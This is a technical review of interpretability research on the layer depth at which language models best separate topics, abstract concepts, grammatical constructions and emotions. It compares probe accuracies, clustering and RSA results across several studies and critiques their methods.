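Henry studied properties more abstract than a text's topic: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each property, he used 250 pairs of texts that contrast in it. He computed his ratio of class-mean distance to spread from the final token's activations at every layer of 35 models, which have 70 million to 14 billion parameters.

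Many of the resulting curves have more than one peak. In OPT-2.7B, which has 32 layers, causation peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23. Henry divides each curve at the valleys between peaks and finds an average of 2.20 regions per concept and model. This count depends on the detector's threshold, which accepts peaks that stand out by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum. In GPT-2-XL, the detector finds ten regions across the seven concepts at this threshold, but only seven, one per concept, at a threshold of 10%.

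The main peaks in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, range from layer 13 for negation to layer 45 for credibility. The other five concepts all peak between layers 21 and 25, close to the middle. These positions don't reliably hold in other models. Credibility peaks at a relative depth of 0.94 in GPT-2-XL, but in a follow-up study by Henry, it peaked in the first quarter of the network in 9 of 28 models.

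Henry had predicted that concepts would peak in a similar order in different models. Across 29 models, the median rank correlation between a model's order and the average order was 0.05, which is practically no agreement. It rose to 0.43 when he defined a concept's depth by its tallest peak instead of by the region with the highest overall score, which also depends on the region's width. Whether negation forms before causation therefore depends on how one defines depth. Henry reports that the study confirmed none of his seven predictions, and he withdrew several claims from an earlier version.

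Henry compared the direction from one class mean to the other at a shallow and a deep peak in separation, for 34 combinations of concept and model. The average cosine similarity for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, compared to about 0.02 for random directions. So the shallow and deep layers separate the same two classes along mostly different directions. Henry leaves open whether the model has two distinct representations or one that rotates gradually.

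The separation often declines after the last peak, though usually not by much. Henry reports a mean decay ratio of 0.848 for 17 concepts in 28 models, which would mean the last layer keeps about 85% of the separation at the last peak.

The exact depths also depend on the texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the pairs for the seven concepts. When Henry compared them with pairs from 14 different models, the peaks moved by a median of about 9 percentage points of depth, so the difference between a peak at 42% depth and one at 50% is too small to interpret. Some pairs also contrast the wrong things. Most of the moral valence pairs contrast good with bad, so both texts express the concept, and the curve shows how well good is separated from bad.

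### Grammatical constructions in BERT

Researchers have also found a peak for grammar before the middle of the network. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) used 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four constructions. Their examples are "She painted the wall red", "He pushed the cart into the garage", "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". BERT has 12 layers, and its developers trained it to restore hidden words. Unlike a position in a decoder-only model, each position in BERT can draw on the words after it as well as those before it, so Liu and Wu could represent each sentence by the vector of a special marker at its start.

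Liu and Wu projected these vectors onto a plane with a method that preserves the distances between them as well as possible. In layers 1 and 2, the four constructions overlap. Clusters appear from layer 3 and are clearest in layers 4 and 5, at relative depths of 0.33 and 0.42. Liu and Wu also measured separation with the GDV and concluded that it is greatest in the middle layers and that later layers maintain information about the construction. A linear classifier could identify the construction from the main words of the sentence at every layer after layer 2, both before and after the layers where the clusters are clearest.

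Sentences like "He fought his way to the top" formed the tightest and most isolated cluster. Liu and Wu attribute this to the construction's unusual combination of form and meaning. But these sentences all contain "way" after a possessive, so the cluster could also reflect shared wording. Sentences that use "his way" in other constructions would be a useful control.

### Middle layers for embeddings, late layers for a classifier

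Two larger comparisons seem to contradict each other. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) took embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts, from every layer of several models and tested them on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models included Pythia and Llama-3, which are decoder-only transformers, BERT, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state updated at each token. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

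Only six of the 32 tasks involve clustering texts, such as scientific papers, Reddit posts and newsgroup messages. Ten others are classification tasks, and the rest involve ranking texts, recognising matching pairs or scoring how similar two sentences are. The average gain therefore measures how useful the vectors are in general, and the separation of topics is one part of that. Also, if a researcher picks the best of several dozen layers after seeing their scores, chance alone will usually make that layer look somewhat better than the last one. This could account for part of a 2% gain but hardly for a 16% gain.

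In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend. They collected up to 20,000 abstracts of scientific preprints from each of six fields (computer science, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics, quantitative biology and statistics), excluding any listed under more than one field. They tested 11 decoder-only models, from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a Mistral model with 24 billion. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they trained a linear support vector machine to tell the two fields apart using the models' representations of the last token of each abstract.

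The average accuracy rose with depth and came close to 100% in the final layers. Most pairs were perfectly separable there, with computer science and electrical engineering the usual exception. Larger models in a family also did better, but this may be mostly because their vectors have more dimensions, which makes any set of labels easier to fit. That can't explain the trend across layers, because the vectors have the same number of dimensions in every layer of a given model.

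In the Gemma and Mistral models, accuracy zigzagged from layer to layer instead of rising smoothly. Saglam and colleagues suggest that this happens in Gemma because layers that attend to nearby tokens alternate with layers that attend to the whole text. For Mistral, they point to the way attention heads share information, but the heads share it the same way in every layer, so this does not explain the zigzag. They acknowledge that testing either explanation would require removing these components one at a time.

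One experiment masked words in the abstracts, beginning with the rarest, to test whether a few technical terms were responsible for the separation. Computer science and electrical engineering became inseparable at a masking threshold of 10%. The other pairs remained largely separable up to 50 or 60%, so for those pairs the final layers must also encode less specific cues, such as common academic words and sentence structure.

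Language models were already known to place categories in separable regions. Skean and colleagues cite 2020 work by Mamou and colleagues as evidence that models encode parts of speech in linearly separable manifolds, which are clouds of vectors that a flat boundary can divide. Researchers have not settled at which depth the separation is greatest, or why the answer varies so much.

### Why the results disagree

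| Study | Models | Categories | Measure | Best separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doimo and colleagues, five examples | Llama-3, Mistral | 57 exam subjects | ARI with density-peak clusters | relative depth 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Doimo and colleagues, fine-tuned | Llama-3, Mistral | four answer letters | ARI with density-peak clusters | second half |
| Henry | 35 models from eight families | seven concepts | distance between class means over spread | varies; 0.27 to 0.94 in GPT-2-XL |
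| Liu and Wu | BERT | four constructions | two-dimensional maps, GDV | layers 4 and 5 of 12 on the maps |
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia, Llama-3, Mamba, BERT | 32 embedding tasks | average task score | often near the middle |
| Saglam and colleagues | 11 decoder-only models | six scientific fields | accuracy of a linear classifier | final layers |

None of these studies relies on silhouette scores. A linear classifier can stay accurate while clusters disappear, because it can use a direction in which the texts vary very little overall. The exam questions are the clearest evidence that accuracy doesn't require clusters, since Llama-3-8B answered them equally well with and without clusters by answer.

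The measure can't be the whole explanation, because the embedding benchmark also includes classification tasks, and the middle layers tended to do best on those too. The amount of data may explain some of this. Saglam and colleagues had thousands of abstracts per field, which is enough to find a boundary along a weak direction. With only a few examples per class, a classifier depends more on the overall distances, so a layer with tidier clusters has an advantage. One could test this by fitting classifiers to the same abstracts with 10, 100 and 10,000 examples per field and checking whether the best layer changes.

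Most abstracts end in a full stop, whose vector at layer 0 is the same for every field, so a classifier that uses only the last token must start near chance and improve over the first layers. An average over all tokens would include the words of the abstract from the start. The use of the last token therefore explains an early rise, but not one that continues to the last layer. Doimo and colleagues also used the last token, and they found the best match with subjects in very early layers.

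Henry cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models encode whether a request is harmful at the last token of the request, but encode refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. Someone who read only one of these positions could conclude that the concept encoded at the other was barely present at any depth. Henry used only the final token and did not test how his curves would change at other positions.

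Exam subjects stop forming clusters halfway through the model, while scientific fields remain separable to the end. This could be because of what the model has to predict next. After an exam question, the next token is a letter from A to D whatever the subject, so knowing that the question is about chemistry helps the model find the answer but is of little use once it has chosen a letter. After a chemistry abstract, the next words are likely to depend on the field.

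Another result from Saglam and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models the same questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. A linear classifier could tell the two versions apart, and its accuracy rose faster across the layers than the accuracy for scientific fields did. They suggest that the hidden states cluster more tightly because the instruction strongly affects how the answer begins. However, a fixed sentence of about 15 tokens is also easier to detect than a topic. A more direct test would be to add the same multiple-choice question after every abstract. If the field then no longer affects the next token and the fields are no longer separated in late layers, the explanation is probably right.

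**The training objective.** Skean and colleagues argue that the advantage of middle layers comes from autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each item from those before it. Part of their evidence is an entropy that describes how widely the token vectors of a single text spread out. If $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length along the $i$-th principal direction, then

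$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia-410M, it drops sharply in the middle layers. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the drop is deeper in larger models. It also grows during training, when the middle layers change more than the early ones. In BERT, the entropy stays high in all layers. But this entropy concerns the tokens within a text, so it can fall without any change in how well different topics separate.

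Skean and colleagues' comparison of image models bears more directly on categories. They trained classifiers on each layer of five vision transformers to recognise the objects in ImageNet pictures. In four of the models, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. One of these four had learned from labelled images and the other three from unlabelled ones, for example by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. The fifth, AIM, had learned to predict the next patch of an image from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

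This suggests that the training objective matters, but it cannot be the only cause. BERT's intermediate layers also outperform its last layer on the text tasks, though BERT is not autoregressive. Mamba is autoregressive, but its entropy is fairly flat across layers. All 11 models in the study of scientific abstracts are autoregressive too, yet their accuracy rose towards the last layers. Only one of the five vision models is autoregressive, and the five differ in more than their objective.

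Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison, because the architecture and the starting weights stay the same. When Doimo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to answer exam questions, clusters by answer appeared in the second half of the network, while the first half changed much less. They also cite earlier work on image classifiers in which clusters by object category appeared only in the last few layers. In both cases, the late clusters correspond to the categories the model was trained to output.

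## At what depth do emotional texts separate best?

Classifiers usually tell emotional texts apart best between the middle of a model and about 85% of the way through. Their accuracy rises steeply over the early layers and then changes much less. It often falls slightly before the output, by at most about three percentage points in the studies that give figures. The depth of the peak depends on the model, on which tokens the researchers read, and on whether the prompt asks for the emotion.

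### Probes at five depths

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) used more than 400,000 short Reddit-style texts in seven classes: Ekman's six emotions plus neutral. They had Qwen3-32B, an open language model, label 300,000 real comments. Because many were neutral, they had the model rewrite some of these to express an emotion. It also wrote about 60,000 new posts and labelled all the additions. More than three quarters of the fear texts were rewritten or generated.

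Zhang and Zhong gave each text to a model as a user message in its chat format and took the hidden state at the last token. At each of five depths, they trained a separate probe, a small two-layer neural network. Unlike a linear probe, it can draw curved boundaries between classes. The test set had the same number of texts from each class, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

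| Depth | Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | LLaMA 3.2-3B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | **77.6%** |
| 75% | **79.8%** | 77.0% |
| 100% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

At layer 0, accuracy is at chance because the chat format ends every prompt with the same marker. A quarter of the way through the layers, it has risen by 49 points in Qwen3-4B and by 59 points in LLaMA 3.2-3B. From the best of the five depths to the last layer, it falls by only 1.1 points in Qwen3-4B and 0.8 points in LLaMA 3.2-3B. With only five depths tested, the true peak could lie anywhere between layers 18 and 36 in Qwen3-4B, and between layers 7 and 21 in LLaMA 3.2-3B.

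Zhang and Zhong give no error bars for these values, but we can estimate the sampling error from the size of the test set. The smallest class has 29,990 texts, of which they held out a tenth, so the test set has about 21,000 texts in all. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ texts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{21{,}000}} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3 points. If the errors at two layers were independent, the difference between the layers would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Since both probes label the same texts, it is probably smaller. The drop in Qwen3-4B is therefore hard to attribute to the choice of test texts, and the smaller drop in LLaMA 3.2-3B is a borderline case. Retraining the probe seems to add little noise, because Zhang and Zhong report the final-layer accuracy twice for each model and the two values differ by less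 than 0.1 points.

Zhang and Zhong suggest that emotion becomes less distinct in the final layer because that layer is preparing for the next token. But even a real drop in probe accuracy could instead come from how the probes were trained. Zhang and Zhong trained every probe for a single pass over the data with the same learning rate, although hidden-state vectors can differ greatly in length between layers. Those settings could suit the last layer less well and make its probe a point less accurate.

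The chat format affects accuracy more than the last quarter of the network does. When Zhang and Zhong gave the same instruction-tuned models the text without the chat format, final-layer accuracy was 3.6 points lower in Qwen3-4B and 5.2 points lower in LLaMA 3.2-3B.

The accuracies also measure how well a probe agrees with Qwen3-32B's labels, rather than with a human reader's judgment. One example in the paper, "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!", is labeled sadness. Zhang and Zhong acknowledge that using one model family to make the data and to test it is circular. This might contribute to the later peak in Qwen3-4B, if its late layers sort texts the same way Qwen3-32B does.

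### Averaging over the whole prompt

The low accuracy at the start depends on reading the last token. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, averaged the hidden states over all tokens instead. They asked each model to classify GoEmotions comments by choosing from a shuffled list of emotions. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear probe, on each pair of emotions and averaged the accuracies over all pairs, so guessing would give 0.5.

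In Gemma-2-9B, the average accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer and peaked at layer 20 of 42. In Mistral-7B, it ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89 and peaked at layer 27 of 32. Choi and Weber describe a rise towards the middle layers and a slight drop in the last ones. That fits Gemma-2-9B, but Mistral-7B peaked later, at a relative depth of 0.84.

With averaging, a classifier can use words such as "love" or "thanks" even in the first layers. Choi and Weber also kept only the comments that the model had labelled correctly, which were 19% of all comments for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Mistral-7B. These probably have the most obvious emotional wording.

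Mistral-7B had the same advantages, but its accuracy started close to chance. A fixed penalty on large probe weights could explain this, because a probe needs larger weights when the hidden states have small norms. If the penalty limited the probes in Mistral-7B's early layers, their accuracies are a poor measure of how much emotional information those layers contain. Rescaling the hidden states at each layer before training the probes would test this.

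For comments that the models got wrong, Choi and Weber measured the position relative to the boundary between the emotion the human raters chose and the one the model named. These comments are slightly closer to the human label in early layers and slightly closer to the model's answer in late layers. A study that compares all comments with human labels could therefore find that agreement declines in late layers, even while the model sorts the comments more and more clearly by its own answer. This may matter for the seven-model GoEmotions study by Iyer and colleagues, in which agreement between clusters and human labels peaks at a relative depth of 0.76 to 0.94.

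### How emotion reaches the last token

If the emotional words are in the text from the beginning, the rise at the last token must partly reflect information moving there from earlier positions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested this by intervening in the models in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. Their texts come from crowd-enVENT, a dataset in which people describe an event that made them feel a given emotion, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife" for fear. Other readers guess the writer's label, out of 13, only about half the time.

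Tak and colleagues used ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and wrote the prompt so that the next token should name the emotion. They trained linear probes on the last token at every layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, probe accuracy peaked by layer 10 of 16 and then stayed about level. The other models also levelled off around their middle layers.

They then used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values in one run with the corresponding values from another. For example, the model processes a description of fear, and the researchers save what attention adds at the last token in five consecutive layers. They then run the model on a description of pride and substitute the saved values. If the model answers "fear", those layers carried the information that decided the answer.

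Patching the attention outputs worked only in a narrow range of middle layers, around layers 9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B. Patching the feed-forward outputs worked slightly later. Tak and colleagues patched five layers at a time, which is a wide window for a 16-layer model, but layer 10 was still the best when they patched single layers. Patching the whole hidden state had no effect in early layers and succeeded from about layer 10 to the end. The late successes are unsurprising, since copying the last hidden state also copies the answer.

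Setting the attention outputs to zero gave a matching result. It did the most damage around layer 10, and beyond a certain depth Tak and colleagues could remove all of the outputs without changing the answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, the last token position first attends to the emotionally important words at layer 9. For a task with similar syntax but no emotion to infer, the final layers mattered most.

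In this prompt, middle-layer attention brings the emotional information to the last token, so a probe that reads only that token improves there. The information may already be present at other tokens in earlier layers. Even at the last token, a linear probe misses some of the information in the early layers. When Tak and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B rose considerably, although the peak stayed around layer 10.

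The finding about attention may not hold for other prompts. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, repeated the patching with a prompt that included solved examples. Patching attention or feed-forward outputs rarely succeeded, even across five layers, and only patching the hidden state worked well.

Tak and colleagues found no late drop, but their choice of texts made one unlikely. They kept only the descriptions for which the model gave its highest score among the 13 emotion words to the correct one. All ten models use RMSNorm before the unembedding. If $h$ is the last hidden state, $g$ the normalisation's learned factors and $u_e$ the unembedding column for emotion $e$, the model's choice is

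$$\arg\max_e \; u_e \cdot \frac{g \odot h}{\operatorname{rms}(h)} = \arg\max_e \; (g \odot u_e) \cdot h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Dividing by the root mean square doesn't change which score is largest, so the right-hand side is a linear classifier of $h$. By construction, this classifier is right for every text they kept. A trained probe could fall short of it only because it had too few examples to find such a boundary. Choi and Weber filtered their texts in the same way, but they averaged over tokens, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to their accuracies.

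### Whether the prompt asks for the emotion

Maheswaran and Desarkar tried to explain why Tak and colleagues had found emotion in the middle layers while Palma and colleagues, also in 2025, had found it in the early ones. They suspected that differences in prompts and datasets were responsible. They trained logistic regressions to detect six emotions from the last token's representation in five instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The texts included tweets, dialogues, crowd-enVENT descriptions and scenarios written by a language model to evoke an emotion. One version of the prompt contained no instruction, and another asked the model to identify the emotion.

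The table gives some of the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31.

| Texts | Instruction | Layer 3 | Layer 15 | Best layer | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | none | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Tweets | identify the emotion | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Event descriptions | none | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Event descriptions | identify the emotion | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

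For tweets, the instruction moves peak accuracy from the first few layers to layers 25 to 27 and raises accuracy at the last layer by 25 points. The same model and tweets can therefore support either "emotion is in the early layers" or "emotion is in the late layers". For the event descriptions, the instruction lowers accuracy slightly in the early layers and raises it by 9 points at the last layer.

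Maheswaran and Desarkar explain this by what the model needs to predict the next token. If it has to name the emotion, its later layers maintain and sharpen the distinction. Otherwise, they argue, other information can replace it. The first half of this explanation fits the results better than the second. Without an instruction, accuracy on tweets falls from 0.57 to 0.51 around layers 21 to 23 and then recovers to 0.54, and accuracy on the event descriptions hardly changes after layer 8. The instruction mostly adds a second rise in accuracy, since there is little decline to prevent.

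Asking for the emotion doesn't always make it easy to read at the last token. In a control experiment, Maheswaran and Desarkar lengthened the instruction, without changing its meaning, to match a prompt with solved examples. On tweets, accuracy at the last layer was then only 0.56, almost the same as with no instruction, compared with 0.75 for the prompt with solved examples. They conclude that extra length alone lowers accuracy and that the examples more than make up for it.

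Separation also depends on the type of text. Accuracy on scenarios written to evoke an emotion reaches 0.89 by layer 3 without any instruction. On the dialogues, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy reaches 1.00 in the middle layers and stays there, so a small decline in separation in the late layers would not show. A perfect score is surprising for six emotions in dialogue, and it is worth checking whether parts of the same conversation are in both the training and test data.

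### Selective neurons in every layer

When researchers look for neurons that respond to emotion instead of training a probe on the whole hidden state, they find hardly any peak across layers. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, did this in the base Llama-3.1-8B model, mainly with neutral sentences that a language model had rewritten to express different emotions. For each neuron, they took its highest activation on any token in each text. They computed the probability that a random text expressing, say, sadness activates the neuron more than a random text expressing something else. They counted the neuron as selective for sadness if this probability, known as the AUROC, was above 0.9.

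The share of selective neurons was about 76% in the first layer, peaked at 79% at layer 26, and was 76.3% in the last layer. Reichman and colleagues see no clear trend and conclude that the network encodes emotion broadly and redundantly. Their result is compatible with a peak in probe accuracy, because their measure uses each neuron separately and depends only on how the neuron ranks the texts. It would not change if later layers stretched some directions and shrank others.

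The shares of neurons that count as selective are so high (98% for sadness) that they may partly reflect text length. A neuron's maximum activation tends to be higher over many tokens than over few, so if the sad versions of the sentences are longer, most neurons will appear selective for sadness. Repeating the count with texts of equal length would show how much of the selectivity remains. Distinctive wording could also raise the shares, even in the first layer.

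### Clusters in two dimensions

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plots emotion clusters that become clearer with depth. Unlike the other studies, it uses texts that are not themselves emotional. Wang and colleagues wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events without explicit emotion words. They gave each one to LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct six times, each time telling it to reply with a different emotion: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. The clusters therefore show how the model represents the emotion it has to express, rather than one it has recognised in the text.

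At the last token of the prompt, the six versions of each event overlap in the first layer's plot. Clusters appear from layer 9 of 28 and look stable after layer 12. The requested emotion affects how the reply begins, so there is little reason to expect the clusters to disappear near the output.

But the overlap in the first plot is misleading. Wang and colleagues also subtracted the average of each event's six hidden states from each of the six, which removes what the versions have in common. A linear probe on the remaining vectors identified the emotion perfectly in the first layer. This layer, which they number 0, already includes one round of attention, so the emotion word in the instruction can influence the last token there. The word's effect is much smaller than the differences between events, which are mostly what the plot shows.

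A flat plot cannot preserve all the distances between points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Six groups that are all equally far apart need at least five dimensions, so in two dimensions some must look closer together than others. In the plots by Wang and colleagues, anger lies near disgust and sadness near fear. This matches human intuition, but confirming that these emotions are close would require measuring the distances in the full space. The plots also lack a separation score for each layer, so readers could easily miss a decline of a few per cent after layer 12.

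The plots by Zhang and Zhong have a different problem. They show the seven probabilities that the probe assigns to each text, reduced to two dimensions, rather than the hidden states. Training pushes the probe to give texts of different classes different probabilities, so a successful probe produces compact clusters even if the hidden states form one continuous cloud. In Qwen3-4B, these clusters tighten from layer 9 to layer 27, and the plots for layers 27 and 36 look almost identical. The contours enclose only the densest part of each class and leave out most of the texts that are hard for the probe to classify, so a one-point drop in accuracy would not be visible.

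### Is the late drop general?

| Study and model | Texts | Tokens read | Measure | Best relative depth | Late drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhong, Qwen3-4B | Reddit-style texts | last | two-layer probe | 0.75 | 1.1 points |
| Zhang and Zhong, LLaMA 3.2-3B | Reddit-style texts | last | two-layer probe | 0.50 | 0.8 points |
| Choi and Weber, Gemma-2-9B | GoEmotions, correctly classified | average | linear probe for each pair | 0.48 | slight |
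| Choi and Weber, Mistral-7B | GoEmotions, correctly classified | average | linear probe for each pair | 0.84 | slight |
| Tak and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | event descriptions, correctly classified | last | linear probe | 0.63 | levels off |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar, Llama-3.1-8B | tweets, no instruction | last | linear probe | about 0.1 | 3 points |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar, Llama-3.1-8B | tweets, emotion requested | last | linear probe | about 0.8 | 2 points |
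| Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-3.2-3B | neutral events, emotional reply requested | last | two-dimensional plots | stable after 0.43 | none visible |
| Reichman and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | rewritten sentences | highest activation | share of selective neurons | 0.81, no clear trend | 2.7 points |

Accuracy often drops slightly between the best layer and the last. Maheswaran and Desarkar report accuracy at every layer for two Llama models, five sets of texts and four prompts, which makes 40 curves. In 34 of them, accuracy at the last layer is 0.01 to 0.03 below the best. In the other six it equals the best, and four of those are the dialogue curves that stay at 1.00.

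As with the embedding tasks, picking the best layer after seeing the scores exaggerates the drop from the best layer to the last. Suppose 16 layers are equally good and random error gives each accuracy a standard deviation of 0.01, as expected with about 1,600 test texts and an accuracy of 0.8. If the errors were independent, the best layer would beat the last by 0.018 on average. The actual effect is smaller because the layers are tested on the same texts, so their errors are correlated, but it could still produce much of a drop of 0.01 to 0.03.

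None of the six studies puts error bars on the change across layers in its main results. Wang and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for the effects of their interventions rather than for the clusters. Choi and Weber describe accuracy at individual layers as noisy because of limited data and random splits. Their rarest emotions have just over 100 usable comments, so some of their classifiers were tested on about 40. In a test that small, one comment changes accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging over more than a hundred pairs of emotions reduces this noise, but the pairs share comments, so their errors are not independent.

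The best evidence for a real drop is therefore the Qwen3-4B result, which used a large test set and compared only five depths. But it covers one model and one set of machine-labelled texts, and the drop is about a sixtieth of the rise before it. Researchers could measure the drop without favouring the best layer by picking that layer on one half of the test texts and comparing it with the last layer on the other half.

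## Does the arrangement of emotion concepts survive into the last layers?

The arrangement mostly survives. In five of six versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, it changes little between the middle of the model and the last layer. In the largest base model (one trained only to predict text, without instruction tuning), it changes substantially over the last two layers. These results come from averages over hundreds of stories per emotion, so they are weaker evidence about individual messages than the probe accuracies are.

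### From stories to a map

Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion vectors as differences of means, using stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The stories for each of the 171 emotions cover the same 100 topics, so subtracting the means largely cancels the effects of topic.

Some differences unrelated to emotion remained, hence the cleaning step. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of the hidden states for emotionally neutral texts, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. From every emotion vector, they removed the first $K$ components, just enough to account for half of the variance:

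$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the $k$-th component, scaled to length one. The cleaned vector $v_e'$ is at right angles to all $K$ components. The main findings also held qualitatively without this step.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes the remaining steps and repeats them on an open model. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of the emotion vectors at a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude. The first component explained about 27% of the variance and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81. The second explained about 14% and correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Both correlations use the 45 emotions that also appear in Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings. K-means with $k = 10$ grouped the vectors into families such as "Exuberant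 Joy", "Hostile Anger" and "Fear and Overwhelm".

Sofroniew and colleagues used a form of RSA to compare the arrangement of emotion concepts across fourteen evenly spaced layers. They measured the cosine similarity between emotions at each layer, then between the layers' tables of these similarities. The arrangement was fairly stable from the early-middle layers onward. But Anthropic hasn't published the values behind this comparison or the model's number of layers, so outsiders can't quantify any late change in Claude.

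### The map in Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell used the base version of Gemma 2 27B and kept every setting that Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed. They had not released their stories, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompts, along with 500 neutral dialogues for the cleaning step. He read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. None contained the emotion word.

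The model has 46 layers, which Hollowell numbers from 0 to 45, with layer 0 being the output of the first layer, not the embedding. At layer 31, the first principal component carried 26.7% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.72 with valence. The second carried 13.4% and had a correlation of 0.67 with arousal. All four values are close to Claude's.

Gemma's ten families also resembled Claude's. Over 50 random starts of k-means, the average ARI between the two models' families was 0.66. Pairs of starts on Gemma's vectors agreed only slightly better, averaging 0.69, so much of the apparent difference between the models could come from the random starts.

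Hollowell then compared all 46 layers with layer 31. The table gives averages for six bands of layers. "Shared neighbours" is how many of an emotion's ten nearest emotions are also among its ten nearest at layer 31. If neighbours were chosen at random, about 0.6 would be shared.

| Layers | Relative depth | RSA to layer 31 | Shared neighbours | First component's share | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
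|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0 to 0.24 | 0.887 | 6.93 | 29.1% | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.26 to 0.46 | 0.898 | 7.09 | 35.2% | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.48 to 0.57 | 0.978 | 8.82 | 29.1% | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.59 to 0.74 | 0.999 | 9.76 | 27.1% | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.998 | 9.55 | 27.5% | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.949 | 8.47 | 31.9% | 0.648 | 0.646 |

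The arrangement of emotion concepts changes most around the middle of the model, then stays almost the same from layer 27 to layer 40. In the last five layers it becomes less similar to the arrangement at layer 31, though on average it is still more similar to it than in the first half of the network. Hollowell's repeat of the fourteen-layer comparison covered only layers 12 to 40, so this late change appeared only in the sweep of all 46 layers.

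Two layers can differ considerably even when their RSA value is close to 1. A value of 0.89 means that the two layers' tables share about 79% of their variation, and 0.949 means about 90%. Layers near layer 31 will also tend to score well because layer 31 is the reference. A lower score elsewhere shows that the emotions are arranged differently there, but not necessarily that they are less clearly separated.

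### Valence and arousal across the layers

The correlation between the first component and valence starts at about 0.5, peaks at 0.749 at layer 34 and declines in the last layers. The component's share of the variance instead peaks at 43% at layer 10, averages 27% in layers 27 to 34, and returns to about 42% at the last layer. The first component can therefore explain more of the variance without being a better measure of valence.

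Arousal is less stable. With the component's direction held fixed from layer to layer, its correlation with arousal is -0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and -0.41 at layer 26. From layer 27 it stays positive, with a peak of 0.74 at layer 38. (The table therefore gives only magnitudes for the layers before 27.)

The model already represents arousal at layer 26, though the second component alone understates this. A combination of the second and third components has a correlation of 0.71 with the arousal ratings at that layer, compared to 0.75 at layer 31. Most of the jump in the second component's correlation, from a magnitude of 0.41 to 0.67, comes from arousal shifting between the two components.

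The arousal result also depends on which emotions are in the set. When Hollowell recomputed the components for random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between the second component and arousal was only 0.43. He therefore does not count arousal as replicated.

### How much of the map comes from word choice

Hollowell also built a map without running the model. He looked up the static embeddings of all tokens in the stories, averaged them from the 50th token onward, and then constructed and cleaned the emotion vectors as before. These vectors reflect which words the stories contain but not their order or context.

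The RSA between this map and layer 31 is 0.882, almost the same as for the first twelve layers. The cosine similarity between "afraid" and "scared" is already 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. The first component correlates with valence at 0.479, so much of the valence structure is present too, but the second component correlates with arousal at only 0.179.

An average over a whole story includes all its emotional words, whereas Zhang and Zhong's probes use only the last token. Stories about afraid and scared characters presumably share many of those words, so a similar map in two layers may only mean that both layers preserve which stories use similar words.

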